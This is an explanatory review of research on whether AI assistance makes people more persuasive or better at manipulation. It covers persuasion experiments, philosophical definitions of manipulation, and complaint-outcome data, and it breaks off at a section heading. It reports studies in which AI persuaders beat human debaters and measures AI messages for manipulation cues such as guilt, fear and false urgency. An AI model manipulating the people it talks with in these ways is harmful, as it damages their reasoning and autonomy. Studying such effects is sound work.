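# Does AI Help with Persuasion Make People More Persuasive, and Does It Make Them Better at Manipulating Others?

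## What would count as AI making a person more persuasive?

Persuasion is influence that works through another person's thinking and that the person could, in principle, resist. This broad definition, from Jones and Bergen's (2024) *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, a review of research on persuasion and deception by language models, covers both honest and manipulative appeals. People have always had help with persuasion, from speechwriters, lawyers and friends who read a draft. Many now get that help from large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, which can write or criticise an appeal, rehearse an argument or conduct the whole conversation. Do people become more persuasive with this help, and do they become better at manipulation, meaning influence that gets around or impairs the recipient's reasoning?

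*Tenant Uses AI to Beat Down His Landlord in Court* (Wilkins, 2026) describes a rent dispute in south London. In 2026 a tenant named David learned that his landlord wanted another £17.92 a month. He looked up similar flats on a property website, then had an AI model draft the paperwork for a legal challenge, check his work and compile the evidence. The tribunal sided with him and cut his existing rent by about $279 a month.

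David's win doesn't show that the AI made him more persuasive, because we don't know what the tribunal would have done with a letter he wrote alone. He might have won anyway. Loc (2026), in *Landlords secure full rent increases in just 28% of cases*, describes an analysis of 74 tribunal decisions in England from September 2026, and in 53 of them the landlord got less than the full increase. Only 12 of the 74 cases ended as well as David's, with a reduction or a rejection, but the rents he found on the website may have won the case whoever wrote the letter.

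Suppose David had asked the same assistant to invent a damp problem, or to hint at a lawsuit he did not intend to bring. If the resulting letter worked better than one he could have written himself, the AI would have made him a better manipulator.

CPS Homes' *Tenants, ChatGPT and the Private Rented Sector* (2026) describes tenants' AI-assisted emails as longer, more assertive and often quasi-legal. This is a letting agent's own account, so it is not neutral, and it describes only the emails' style. In *Your Landlord Has a Solicitor. You Have ChatGPT. We Need to Talk*, Bouzekrai (2026) recalls a client who came to a University of Sussex housing clinic with nine legal grounds, stated clearly and confidently, based on AI advice that turned out to be partly incomplete and partly wrong. An appeal can sound strong and still be incorrect, and even one that is strong and correct may not persuade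 its recipient, which is the effect persuasion experiments try to measure.

### Drafting help, coaching and delegation

David used drafting help, meaning the AI wrote text that he sent as his own. In coaching, the AI gives practice, feedback or examples beforehand, and the persuader then works without it. For example, David could have rehearsed the hearing against a chatbot playing the landlord and then gone in alone. In delegation, the person only sets the goal, and the AI conducts the conversation. According to Bisaha (2026), in *Chatbots are becoming a new reality for renters*, landlords already delegate some of their dealings with tenants to AI, though much of that is presumably routine administration rather than persuasion.

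A result for one kind of help does not carry over to the others, because the recipient meets something different in each case.

With drafting help, the model's own words reach the recipient, so the gain depends on how good the draft is and how the person changes it. People often change very little. Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, asked 1,501 British writers to edit an AI-generated paragraph until it reflected their opinion. The writers changed it only 23% of the time, mostly in small ways. Choosing among drafts may also add little. *Persuasion with Large Language Models*, a survey by Noels, Rogiers and colleagues (2024), describes an experiment by Bai and colleagues in which people picked the most persuasive of several AI drafts to show to others. The chosen drafts did no better, statistically,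 than raw AI output. A study of drafting help can therefore come close to measuring how persuasive AI is on its own.

With coaching, none of the model's words reach the recipient, and the persuader has to learn something, remember it and use it at human speed. In the text conversations in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), debaters who had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while AI systems produced 294 words in under a second. If some of an AI's success comes from producing so much text so quickly, coaching cannot pass on that advantage.

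When a person delegates persuasion to an AI, their own skill matters little. A campaign manager who has a chatbot talk to ten thousand voters may change many minds and still be no better at arguing than before. Whether this makes the manager "more persuasive" depends on whether the phrase refers to what someone can achieve with the AI or what they can do without it afterward. Both meanings are reasonable, and a study of one is weak evidence about the other.

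### How experiments measure a change of mind

Studies usually measure attitude change, which is how much a recipient's agreement with a statement shifts. The experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues are a good example of the method. A recipient first answers three questions about a UK policy proposal, each on a scale from 0 to 100, and the average is their starting attitude. Software then randomly assigns the recipient to chat with a human persuader, an AI persuader or, in the control group, a chatbot that discusses a neutral topic. The researchers do not tell recipients whether their partner is human. After the conversation, which lasted a median of 14 minutes, the recipient answers the same three questions again.

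The control group measures how much recipients' answers change without a persuader. In an invented example, recipients who met a persuader move from 40 to 47 on average, and control recipients move from 40 to 42. Nobody tried to persuade the control group, so something else must have caused its 2-point change; perhaps answering the same questions twice makes people reconsider. The estimated effect of the persuader is therefore 7 − 2 = 5 percentage points (pp), where one pp is one point on the 0–100 scale. This average could mean that the persuader moved everyone a little, or moved one recipient in ten by 50 points and the rest not at all.

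Random assignment makes the groups alike, apart from chance, in everything except the treatment. Suppose that, without it, consumers who chose to draft their complaints with AI won refunds more often than those who didn't. The AI might have caused the difference, but people who use AI may also be more likely to keep their receipts. If a researcher randomly chooses whose complaints get AI help, both groups will have about the same proportion of careful consumers, and any remaining gap in refunds is much easier to attribute to the AI.

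Any such estimate would vary a little with a different set of recipients, so researchers report a 95% confidence interval around it. If they repeated the experiment many times, about 95% of the intervals computed this way would contain the true value. When Hackenburg and colleagues compared AI systems with elite debaters, the AI systems moved recipients 4.6 pp further, with an interval from 3.1 to 6.1, which is well above zero. If an interval includes zero, there may be no effect, but the experiment hasn't shown that there is none.

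The method is fairly narrow because it tests persuasion between strangers and measures ratings rather than decisions. David needed a ruling from his tribunal, and a friendlier attitude alone would not have helped him. When the researchers went back to recipients five to ten months later, the effect of the AI persuaders had shrunk from 12.9 pp to 1.9 pp, and that of the human persuaders from 7.3 pp to 0.4 pp, which is indistinguishable from zero.

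### Person alone, person with AI, AI alone

Uplift is how much more persuasive a person is with AI help than the same person would be without it. Measuring it requires comparing people working alone with people using AI. Studies often compare people alone with AI alone instead, and the headline that AI beats people comes from those studies. They can't show whether AI makes people more persuasive, because they don't test people using AI.

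After the AI systems had beaten the debaters, 43 of them came back for two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool. They could chat with the AI, see how the researchers had prompted it, and find out what it would have said at any point in their own past conversations. They then tried again on the same issues and did better by 1.0 percentage point, with an interval from −0.5 to +2.5, which is consistent with a small loss, no change or a modest gain. The AI was clearly more persuasive than the debaters, but it had not clearly made them more persuasive. The results also don't show how the debaters would have done with drafting help, because the researchers had disabled copying and pasting to keep AI text out of the human side of the conversations.

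The inference also fails in the other direction, because an AI that performs worse than people can still improve their performance. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) describes an experiment on classifying pictures of birds in which people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and people with the AI 90%. When the task was spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone scored 55%, the AI alone 73%, and the two together 69%. The AI's help raised people's accuracy on the reviews by 14 points, but the combination was still 4 points less accurate than the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues call a gain over the person alone "human augmentation", the same thing as uplift, and reserve "synergy" for a combination that outperforms both the person and the AI.

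Augmentation without synergy is the common pattern. An update by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (October 2026) in *AutoAnalysis* pools 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers on generative AI. On average, people with AI beat people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. But in the 171 comparisons where the AI was also tested alone, the combination fell an average of 0.35 standard deviations short of whichever did better by itself. The tasks range far beyond persuasion, so these averages are a poor guide to what a persuader should expect. They are still a reason not to assume that a person and an AI together will do better than either would alone.

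The work by Röttger and colleagues comes closest to a clean measurement of how much drafting help from AI increases persuasion, because the same writers produced a paragraph with AI and one without. Almost 8,000 readers, unaware of any AI involvement, rated their agreement with political propositions before and after reading. Each reader also read a control paragraph on a topic such as coral reefs or lighthouses. The AI-assisted paragraphs moved readers 1.41 points further than the writers' own. This result applies to people with AI help, but the researchers left out cases where the writer preferred their own version, and the light editing makes it hard to tell what the people contributed to the assisted paragraphs.

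### Honest and manipulative appeals

To test whether AI also helps with manipulation, an experiment needs to compare honest and manipulative appeals, each made with and without AI, which doubles the number of conditions from two to four. The numbers below are invented.

| | Without AI | With AI | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest appeals | 5 pp | 8 pp | 3 pp |
| Manipulative appeals | 4 pp | 9 pp | 5 pp |

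In this example, the help raises honest appeals by 3 pp, from 5 to 8, and manipulative ones by 5 pp, from 4 to 9. Manipulative appeals gain 2 pp more and become the stronger choice. A larger gain doesn't always have that result. If manipulative appeals had risen from 1 pp to 6, they would still have gained 2 pp more, but honest appeals would have remained stronger.

If the effect of manipulative appeals rises from 4 pp to only 7 pp, with the other figures unchanged, both uplifts are 3 pp and AI helps honest and manipulative persuaders equally. If it rises to 6 pp, manipulators gain 2 pp and honest persuaders gain 3 pp, a difference of −1 pp. In all of these cases, AI has made people better at manipulating others. The question in the title can therefore mean either whether AI gives manipulation any uplift or whether it gives manipulation more uplift than it gives honest persuasion, and the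 two can have different answers.

Whether to measure the uplift for dishonest persuaders alone or compare it with the uplift for honest ones depends on the situation. The target of a scam usually hears only from the scammer, so any uplift for the scammer harms the target, even if AI also helps charities write better letters. In an election or a public argument, honest and dishonest advocates compete for the same audience, so equal uplift might roughly cancel out and the difference matters more. A company deciding what its assistant should refuse to write would want both figures.

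The comparison can also depend on whether gains are measured in percentage points or as proportions. Suppose (again inventing numbers) that AI help raises the effect of honest appeals from 8 percentage points to 12, and of manipulative ones from 2 to 5. Honest appeals gain more in percentage points, 4 against 3, but manipulative appeals gain far more proportionally, becoming two and a half times as effective while honest ones become one and a half times as effective. Percentage points are usually the better choice because they measure how far opinion moves. A claim that AI "more than doubles" someone's power to manipulate may rest on a very small starting figure.

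The comparative reading also takes more data to settle. Suppose each cell in the table has 1,000 recipients, each recipient sees one appeal, and individual changes in rating have a standard deviation of 20 points. An uplift compares two averages, so its 95% interval is about ±1.96 × 20 × √(2/1000), or ±1.75 pp. The honest uplift of 3 pp then runs from about 1.2 to 4.8 and the manipulative uplift of 5 pp from about 3.2 to 6.8, so both intervals exclude zero. The difference between the uplifts depends on four averages, which widens its interval to about ±2.5 pp, and the estimate of 2 pp runs from −0.5 to 4.5. The experiment would therefore show that AI helps manipulators but would not establish whether it helps them more than it helps honest persuaders. Estimating the difference as precisely as a single uplift would take 2,000 recipients per cell, or 8,000 in all, four times as many as the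 single uplift needs.

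## What separates manipulation from persuasion?

To compare honest appeals with manipulative ones, an experimenter has to decide which are which, and people disagree about that. Take an invented charity that pays for cataract operations. One operation costs £60, and nine patients in ten see better afterwards. The charity also spends 40% of its income on offices and fundraising, so a donor has to give £100 to pay for one operation. Its fundraiser could write four letters:

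- an accurate letter, with all of these facts
- a selectively true letter, without the 40%, so that readers conclude that £60 buys an operation
- a falsely urgent letter, with all the facts plus an invented deadline of Friday
- a guilt-inducing letter, with all the facts and a last line that reads, "You spent this much on yourself last month. Could you tell a patient to her face why she has to stay blind?"

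Nearly everyone would call the falsely urgent letter manipulative, because it contains a lie. Whether any of the others is manipulative depends on what manipulation is, and philosophers have given several answers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), which the philosopher Robert Noggle revised in 2026, surveys most of them, though Noggle favors an answer of his own.

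### Bypassing reason

Taken literally, the idea that manipulation bypasses people's reasoning altogether sets a very high bar. Subliminal advertising as people usually imagine it would meet that bar, because the message flashes past too fast to notice and viewers want a Coke without having thought about it. (Real subliminal advertising probably doesn't work like that.) But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, people faced with exaggeration, nagging or a guilt trip are still deliberating. The readers of all four letters are deliberating too, including those who read the one with the lie in it.

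A looser version counts any non-rational influence as manipulation, which is too broad. Graphic pictures of what smoking does can influence people without telling them anything new, and someone who dresses up for an interview gives the employer little evidence of what they are like on other days. Neither looks like manipulation. One reply is that emotions are part of reasoning, so a frightening picture of a real danger can be a rational appeal. That is plausible, but it leaves the question of which emotional appeals are rational, which is close to the original question.

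The legal scholar Cass Sunstein treats manipulation as a matter of degree. According to Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, Sunstein considers an influence more manipulative the further it falls short of sufficiently engaging people's ability to reflect. Klenk objects, citing the philosopher Anne Barnhill, that many harmless influences don't aim at reflection at all. Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, mentions a passenger who yells to warn the driver of an accident. The yell is plainly innocent, but it hardly invites reflection. Sunstein could answer that a yell engages the driver sufficiently when there is no time for more. But applying the definition would then depend almost entirely on how one interprets "sufficiently", and two researchers could reach opposite answers about the guilt-inducing letter.

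### Trickery

In *Manipulative Actions*, Noggle (1996) treats manipulation as a broad kind of trickery that goes beyond the liar's attempt to give someone a false belief. On this account, a manipulator tries to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the ideals for them, such as that a belief should be true and an emotion should suit the situation. Shakespeare's Iago is a good example, because he gives Othello unjustified suspicions and feelings as well as false beliefs.

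Whether someone is manipulating depends on their own ideals, just as whether they are lying depends on what they think is true. A fundraiser who sends the guilt-inducing letter believing that comfortable people should feel guilty about curable blindness is not manipulating anyone, but a colleague who sends the same letter while thinking the guilt absurd is. Some philosophers prefer objective ideals, which would mean judging both fundraisers the same way. Barnhill adds that the recipient must fall short of the ideals in a way that is typically against their interests. The selectively true letter counts as trickery if the fundraiser wants readers to think that £60 buys an operation.

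Pressure is a hard case for attempts to define manipulation as causing false beliefs or unfitting emotions. In *Interpersonal Manipulation*, Klenk describes a husband, a terrible cook, who tells his wife he will hurt himself if she doesn't eat his food. She needn't believe anything false, and her alarm may be fitting, yet this seems a clear case of manipulation. Noggle replied in 2025 with what he calls the Mistake Account. He argues that pressure works by getting people to act against their own better judgement, and that this is a mistake just as a false belief is.

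Some pressure probably doesn't work this way. In another of Klenk's cases, a man called Taylor finds cheap lodgings in a fraternity house. He hates drinking but drinks anyway because he feels he must do so to keep his place. Taylor may have judged correctly that the low rent is worth the hangovers. If so, he has made no mistake, and Noggle would have to say that the other residents did not manipulate him.

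### Hidden influence

Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence, which the recipient isn't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. It works by exploiting weaknesses in how people make decisions. The selectively true letter fits this definition because readers can't see what the fundraiser left out, and the falsely urgent letter fits because readers don't know that the deadline is invented. The guilt-inducing letter doesn't fit, because any adult can see what its last line is for.

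Klenk concedes that this account is attractive because it distinguishes manipulation from both rational persuasion and coercion, which happen in the open. Someone who hands over a wallet at gunpoint, for example, knows why they are doing it.

Barnhill's counterexample is a guilt trip. Janice has booked a holiday in New York, which her father thinks is too dangerous. All weekend he tells her that her parents will be sick with fear, and she feels so guilty that she cancels. Barnhill calls this manipulation, although nothing about it is hidden. Someone who thinks manipulation must be hidden can reply that if Janice could not resist, her father coerced her, and if she could, she acted on a bad reason and the decision was her own. But these two options seem to leave out most guilt trips, which can be resisted but aren't innocent, and which people ordinarily call manipulation.

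Klenk also objects that defining manipulation as hidden influence makes it depend on how alert the recipient is. Under this definition, a salesman who plays on a car buyer's pride has not manipulated her if she notices, even though he would have done exactly the same to a less observant buyer. The definition may survive this objection, because the salesman still attempted to manipulate her, just as a lie that nobody believes is still an attempt to deceive. But it is hard to use in experiments, because the same message would be manipulative for recipients who miss the trick and not for those who spot it.

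AI also raises the question of what must be hidden for influence to count as manipulation. It could be the persuader's aim, the psychological mechanism or, as Klenk notes, how the message was produced. If undisclosed AI authorship is enough, then all the AI-assisted paragraphs in the experiment by Röttger and colleagues were manipulative, because readers did not know that AI had helped. That is hard to accept when a paragraph gives someone's honest opinion.

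### Pressure short of coercion

Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King, who write on medical consent, describe a doctor who makes it clear that he will be upset if a patient refuses a drug. The patient isn't convinced the drug is the best course, but takes it to stay on good terms with the doctor. Faden and her co-authors count this as manipulation because it falls between persuading the patient with reasons and leaving him no choice.

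The pressure account handles nagging, peer pressure and emotional blackmail well. It counts the guilt-inducing letter as manipulation, and probably the falsely urgent one too, since a deadline hurries people. The selectively true letter puts no pressure on anyone, but many people would still call it manipulative. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most supporters of the account claim only that pressure is one way to manipulate, not that it is a complete definition.

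The usual fix is an either-or definition. Joel Rudinow proposed in 1978 that people manipulate by deception or by playing on a supposed weakness in the other person. The weakness condition usefully excludes a friend who keeps giving good arguments after being asked to stop, which is annoying but not manipulative. Rudinow's definition fits more cases than one based on trickery or pressure alone, but it doesn't explain why one word should cover two such different things.

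### Indifference to reasons

Klenk's own account depends on why the persuader chose the method. Someone manipulates when they want a recipient to do, think or feel something and don't care whether their method shows the recipient any reasons for it. They may still care whether the recipient has good reasons. A father may know that his daughter has excellent reasons to wear a coat and still frighten her into it because that is quicker. In *Interpersonal Manipulation*, Klenk compares manipulation to bullshit in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense, which means speaking without caring whether what you say is true.

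One way to apply the account is to ask whether the persuader would have chosen another method if this one had not revealed reasons. A fundraiser who tests forty letters and sends whichever raises the most money would send that letter whether or not it revealed reasons. On this account, the fundraiser is manipulating people even if the letter is accurate.

This one feature covers lies, omissions, guilt and nagging, as well as manipulation that nobody planned. It may also cover machines. Cardiff University's *Rethinking Manipulation* explains that the account concerns an influence's function rather than anyone's intention, so it can apply to the design of a website. This would help with cases where someone delegates the persuading to an AI and may never read the conversation. If manipulation requires intent, it is unclear whether anyone has manipulated the recipient in such a case.

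The hardest case for the account is an example Klenk uses to support it. A politician who doesn't care about the environment discovers that voters do, gives them good arguments for protecting it, and wins. Klenk classes this as manipulation. But defence lawyers also present sound evidence because it wins cases, and a jury that follows the evidence has reasoned well.

Klenk can reply that the account defines manipulative action, not what makes someone a victim of it, and that it doesn't make manipulation wrong by definition. The politician may act manipulatively even though the voters' reasoning is sound. This reply is consistent, but it separates the meaning of "manipulative" somewhat from the impaired reasoning that worries people about AI.

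### A scheme from AI research

AI researchers have no agreed definition either. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024), a paper mainly by researchers at Google DeepMind, offers a simpler scheme. It uses "persuasion" in the same broad sense as Jones and Bergen, and divides it into rational persuasion and manipulation. Rational persuasion relies on relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Manipulation, which includes deception, exploits cognitive biases and mental shortcuts, or misrepresents information, in ways likely to damage the recipient's decision-making.

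Other writers, including Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, use "persuasion" only for rational persuasion, so nothing can be both persuasion and manipulation. The disagreement is partly about words, but it affects how to read a result. If an AI changes minds by lying, El-Sayed and colleagues would call it persuasive, but under the narrower definition it hasn't persuaded anyone. So a finding that AI made people "more persuasive" doesn't by itself show whether they gave better reasons.

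El-Sayed and colleagues also separate two kinds of harm. Process harm is damage to a person's autonomy or reasoning caused by how someone influences them. Outcome harm is any bad result of the new belief or action. In their scheme, manipulation always involves process harm and rational persuasion never does. Either can lead to outcome harm. The accurate letter might convince a reader to give away money that he needs for rent, which is outcome harm without process harm. The guilt-inducing letter might lead a rich reader to pay for an operation and never regret it, in which case the only harm is in the process.

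They admit that rational persuasion and manipulation are hard to separate in practice. A fitness coach may cite good evidence about exercise and shame a client about their body in the same session. Their scheme covers AI that talks to people directly and AI text that a person uses word for word, so it applies to delegation and drafting help. It leaves out advice on how to be more persuasive, which is much of what coaching provides.

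Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, turned the scheme into measurements. Their stand-in for process harm is propensity, the share of an AI's messages that contain at least one of eight cues:

- appeals to guilt
- appeals to fear
- maligning other groups
- making people doubt their surroundings
- making people doubt their own perception
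- false promises
- pressure to conform
- false urgency or scarcity

They use efficacy, the change in recipients' beliefs and behaviour, as a proxy for outcome harm. They studied AI as the persuader, not people using AI as a tool, and found that how often the cues appeared did not consistently predict success.

Both stand-ins are imprecise. A changed belief isn't necessarily a harm, and Akbulut and colleagues call their measure "persuasive" efficacy because honest arguments in the same conversation may have caused the change. Not all philosophers accept that manipulation always does some harm. Shlomo Cohen argues that it isn't typically bad, since people use it all the time to put each other at ease. Defenders of the scheme can reply that the harm in the process may be small and that other considerations can outweigh it, as when an interrogator manipulates a terrorist into revealing where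 a bomb is.

The table sets this list of cues beside the philosophical accounts. Each entry says whether the letter is manipulative.

| | Accurate | Selectively true | Falsely urgent | Guilt-inducing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bypassing reason, taken literally | No | No | No | No |
| Trickery (Noggle, 1996) | No | If the writer wants to mislead | Yes | If the writer thinks the guilt undeserved |
| Hidden influence | No | Yes | Yes | No |
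| Pressure | No | No | Probably | Yes |
| Indifference | Depends on why the writer chose it | Depends on why the writer chose it | Depends on why the writer chose it | Depends on why the writer chose it |
| The eight cues | No | No | Yes | Yes |

Even the AI researchers disagree about the selectively true letter. El-Sayed and colleagues include cherry-picking among their mechanisms of persuasion, in a group they rate as an intermediate risk, but cherry-picking is not one of the eight cues. In the later experiments, even the control group read one-sided information, so comparisons with that group can't isolate the effect of selective truth.

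Some philosophers conclude that no definition will work. Cohen thinks that manipulation has a cluster of typical features, none of them essential, and no sharp boundary. Barnhill argues that, for many purposes, people can skip the definition, identify the feature that prompted the complaint, and ask whether that kind of influence is a problem.

### True claims that nobody examines

Suppose a donor tells the charity's chatbot that she has doubts, and within seconds it sends her forty true and relevant statements about eye surgery. She checks none of them and gives £100. An AI can do this easily, since the systems that out-persuaded the elite debaters wrote so quickly.

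Akbulut and colleagues write that rational persuasion succeeds only if the evidence withstands the recipient's scrutiny. The chatbot has supplied relevant facts, but the donor has not scrutinised any of them, so the exchange doesn't fit their description of rational persuasion. It doesn't count as manipulation by their measurements either, because the forty statements contain none of the eight cues.

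There is a reasonable case for calling it manipulation when a chatbot sends a donor forty claims at once. El-Sayed and colleagues say that arguments in technical language the recipient can't understand are manipulation "masked as rational persuasion", and forty claims may be just as hard to assess. The donor may assume that anyone with so many facts must be right. If the chatbot sends that many because volume works, it is exploiting that mental shortcut.

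But people often accept unchecked statements from doctors and encyclopedias, and trusting a reliable source isn't a failure of reasoning. The number of claims seems to matter less than whether the donor would still give if she had time to check them, and whether they fairly represent what is known. Forty true statements in favour of a charity can leave someone with a less accurate picture of it than three for and three against, and counting false statements wouldn't reveal the problem.

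### What this means for measurement

The choice of definition can reverse a study's result. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI help increases the effect of the accurate letter by 3 pp, the selectively true one by 5, the falsely urgent one by 2 and the guilt-inducing one by 1. A researcher who defines manipulation as hidden influence would class the selectively true and falsely urgent letters as manipulative, and would report that AI helps manipulators more (an average of 3.5 pp, against 2 pp for honest letters). A researcher who uses the eight cues would class the falsely urgent and guilt-inducing letters as manipulative, and would report from the same data that AI helps honest persuaders more (4 pp, against 1.5 pp for manipulative letters). Researchers can avoid this by reporting each tactic separately, which is roughly what Barnhill's advice implies.

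The same words can be honest from one sender and manipulative from another, so labelling the words correctly isn't always enough. A volunteer who repeats the Friday deadline because head office told her about it has made an honest mistake, while the manager who invented it is deceiving people. This difference hardly matters when researchers are studying the message's effect on readers, since both senders leave them with the same false belief. But to find out whether AI makes people better at manipulating others, researchers need to know what the sender believed and wanted. They can ask senders, or control this by telling some to mislead and others to be honest.

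The standard might also depend on whether a person or an AI wrote the words. Tarsney argues in *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI* that AI-generated content should meet stricter standards against deception and manipulation than people ordinarily apply to each other. A letter that would be acceptable if the fundraiser wrote it herself could then be unacceptable if a chatbot drafted it for her.

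Drafting help makes the sender's state of mind harder to determine, because people can send claims they have never thought about. Someone who sends an unchecked AI draft because it sounds strong isn't deceiving anyone, since deception requires an intention to create a false belief. They may well be manipulating on Klenk's account, because they didn't care whether the draft showed the recipient any real reasons. The philosopher Marcia Baron similarly holds that wanting to get one's way and being reckless about the means can be enough for manipulation. AI help could therefore increase manipulation without making anyone more dishonest, and a study that tests only persuaders who know they are lying would not detect that increase.

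## Do people persuade better when AI writes or edits their text?

People usually persuade slightly better when AI writes or edits their text, and weak writers seem to gain the most. The best evidence comes from a study by Röttger and colleagues, in which writers expressed the same opinions with and without AI. Data on real complaints and job applications mostly show the same pattern, but it is harder to tell how much of the improvement in those cases is due to the AI.

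### How AI changed the impression writers made

Each of the 1,501 writers in the main study received three political propositions, such as "The UK should mandate COVID-19 vaccinations for all eligible citizens." For each, they rated their agreement, listed their reasons as bullet points and wrote a paragraph of at least 100 words. A 2025 version of Claude, ChatGPT or DeepSeek then wrote a paragraph from either the rating, the bullet points or the writer's paragraph.

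Writers could edit the AI's paragraph, but did so only 23% of the time. They then said which version they would rather use to explain their opinion to someone. They preferred the AI version in 63% of cases and their own in 16%, and had no preference in the rest. They had already written their own paragraphs, so a wish to save effort probably doesn't explain the choice.

The researchers then had 10,017 other people rate the paragraphs without telling them that AI might be involved. The table gives the average difference AI made, in points on a 0–100 scale.

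| How the paragraph or its writer seemed | Change with AI |
|---|---|
| Informative | +23.4 |
| Optimistic | +9.6 |
| Clear | +9.5 |
| Confident | +7.8 |
| Extreme in their opinion | +4.5 |
| Friendly | +4.5 |
| Open to changing their mind | −0.8 |
| Angry | −3.7 |

Readers also thought the assisted writers were richer and better educated. Röttger and colleagues call all of these changes distortions, including those most writers would welcome.

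The changes were larger when the model had more to fill in. Across the 20 qualities that readers rated from 0 to 100, the average change was 10.5 points when the model saw only the writer's rating and 4.8 when it rewrote a finished paragraph. The changes also depended heavily on how the writer came across without AI. Writers at the 10th percentile for apparent confidence in their own paragraphs gained 18.3 points of it from the AI, while those at the 90th percentile gained 2.6.

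### Trust and persuasion

The team ran two more experiments to test whether seeming clear and confident changes how people treat a writer. In the first, 802 readers played a trust game. Each reader saw a paragraph, received 20p and decided how much of the money to give the writer. The researchers told readers that the writer would get three times that amount and could return some of it. Readers gave 1.56p more when the writer had used AI. The money was real for readers, but the writers made no decisions because the researchers had fixed the returns in advance. The game therefore measured only how trustworthy the writers seemed.

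The second was the persuasion experiment with 7,996 readers, in which AI-assisted paragraphs had an average advantage of 1.41 points. The advantage was 2.87 points where AI had changed readers' impressions the most, but there was no significant advantage where it had changed them the least.

The 1.41 figure comes from an unusual selection of paragraphs, so it is not an estimate of what a typical user gains. The researchers used only paragraphs that AI had written from bullet points. From these they took the 200 pairs in which the AI and human versions came across most differently and the 200 in which they came across most alike, leaving out the pairs in between. Someone who asks an AI only to polish a finished paragraph would probably gain less, since the AI changes less.

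### Does the distortion do the persuading?

Röttger and colleagues conclude that the effects on trust and persuasion come from distortion, not from AI assistance as such, but their design doesn't establish this. They randomised which paragraph a reader saw, so the AI versions really were more persuasive than the human ones they replaced. However, they only measured the amount of distortion and sorted the pairs by it afterwards. AI distorts weak writing the most, so the effects they attribute to distortion could be due to the weakness of the original paragraphs.

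In an invented example, a weak writer's paragraph moves readers by 2 points, a strong writer's moves them by 5, and the AI's version of either moves them by 5. The AI's advantage is 3 points for the weak writer and zero for the strong one. The AI would also distort the weak writer's paragraph more, because it had more to change. Distortion and the AI's advantage would therefore rise together even if the AI was only replacing bad paragraphs with decent ones.

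The way the researchers measured distortion makes this more likely. They averaged the changes in all 20 qualities, including how clear, relevant and informative a paragraph seems, so an AI that adds two good reasons to a thin argument counts as distorting it.

A fairer test would randomly assign readers to one of two AI versions for the same writer, one faithful and one distorting. Röttger and colleagues produced drafts that distorted less in another study, but they measured how those drafts came across, not whether they persuaded anyone.

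AI-assisted paragraphs may persuade because they contain better reasons, or because they make writers seem more certain and better educated than they are. The second is closer to manipulation, because readers are relying on a false impression of the writer. Both are probably happening to some extent.

Another problem is that the writers and the AI were explaining an opinion, and neither was asked to persuade. People who badly wanted to change a reader's mind might write more persuasively on their own, which would shrink the uplift, but an AI instructed to persuade might also do better, which would increase it.

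### Choosing among AI drafts

In *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues*, Bai, Voelkel and colleagues (2025) asked people to write persuasive messages, and in the first experiment they offered $100 for the most persuasive one. In two experiments from late 2022, Americans read a message supporting a ban on smoking in public places or on assault weapons. Some read a message written by a person, and others read one written by GPT-3 or GPT-3.5. A third group read an AI message that a person had chosen from five as the most likely to persuade. The table shows how much more each kind of message changed readers' views than a neutral text did.

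| | Person's own message | AI message | AI message picked by a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoking ban | 3.4 pp | 3.6 pp | 5.0 pp |
| Assault weapons ban | 2.4 pp | 1.8 pp | 2.4 pp |

Across both experiments, the picked messages did better than the unpicked ones by 0.94 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −0.01 to 1.88. The difference just misses statistical significance, but the interval includes gains of almost 2 points, which would be large compared with the effects in the table.

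People who chose among AI drafts were not clearly more persuasive than people who wrote their own messages. The difference was 0.56 percentage points, with an interval from −0.94 to 2.06.

This result looks less favourable to AI than the one from Röttger and colleagues. The difference could come from the much older models Bai and colleagues used, or from the $100 prize that gave the human writers a reason to try.

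### Complaints to financial firms

American consumers who have a dispute with a bank or a debt collector can complain through a government agency, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which publishes many of the complaints along with the firms' responses. Shin, Kim and Shin (2026), in *The adoption and efficacy of large language models*, analysed 1.1 million of them. After the release of ChatGPT, firms gave some form of relief, such as a refund or a corrected record, in 49.3% of the cases where AI had probably written the complaint and in 39.9% of the cases where a person probably had. (The figures of 56% and 37% that Jones and Bergen quote come from an early draft of the same research.)

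Consumers chose whether to use AI, so the 9.4-point gap may partly reflect other differences between those who used it and those who didn't. To address this, the researchers used instrumental variables, which should affect whether the firm gives relief only by affecting whether people use AI. They chose two features of the consumer's zip code: how many households had internet access and how many residents spoke a language other than English at home. Both predicted AI use. If these features meet that condition, and complaints from zip codes with higher predicted AI use succeed more often, then AI must be the cause. Estimated this way, AI raised the chance of relief by 6.9 percentage points, with an interval from 4.9 to 8.9.

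The weak point is the assumption that the two zip code features affect relief only through AI use. Shin and colleagues checked this on 624,588 complaints from before ChatGPT and found that neither feature predicted relief, which supports the assumption. But the check can't detect anything that changed after ChatGPT arrived. AI may have led people to file complaints they otherwise wouldn't have, and their cases may be stronger or weaker than usual. The researchers acknowledge this possibility.

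They also found that, among otherwise similar complaints, the people who turned to AI would have had worse prospects without it. That alone would make the raw gap smaller than their estimate. The raw gap is larger because, unlike their estimate, it doesn't account for the kind of dispute, the financial product or the month. If they are right, AI helps most where people would otherwise have struggled, which fits the pattern among the British writers.

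#### What the detector misses

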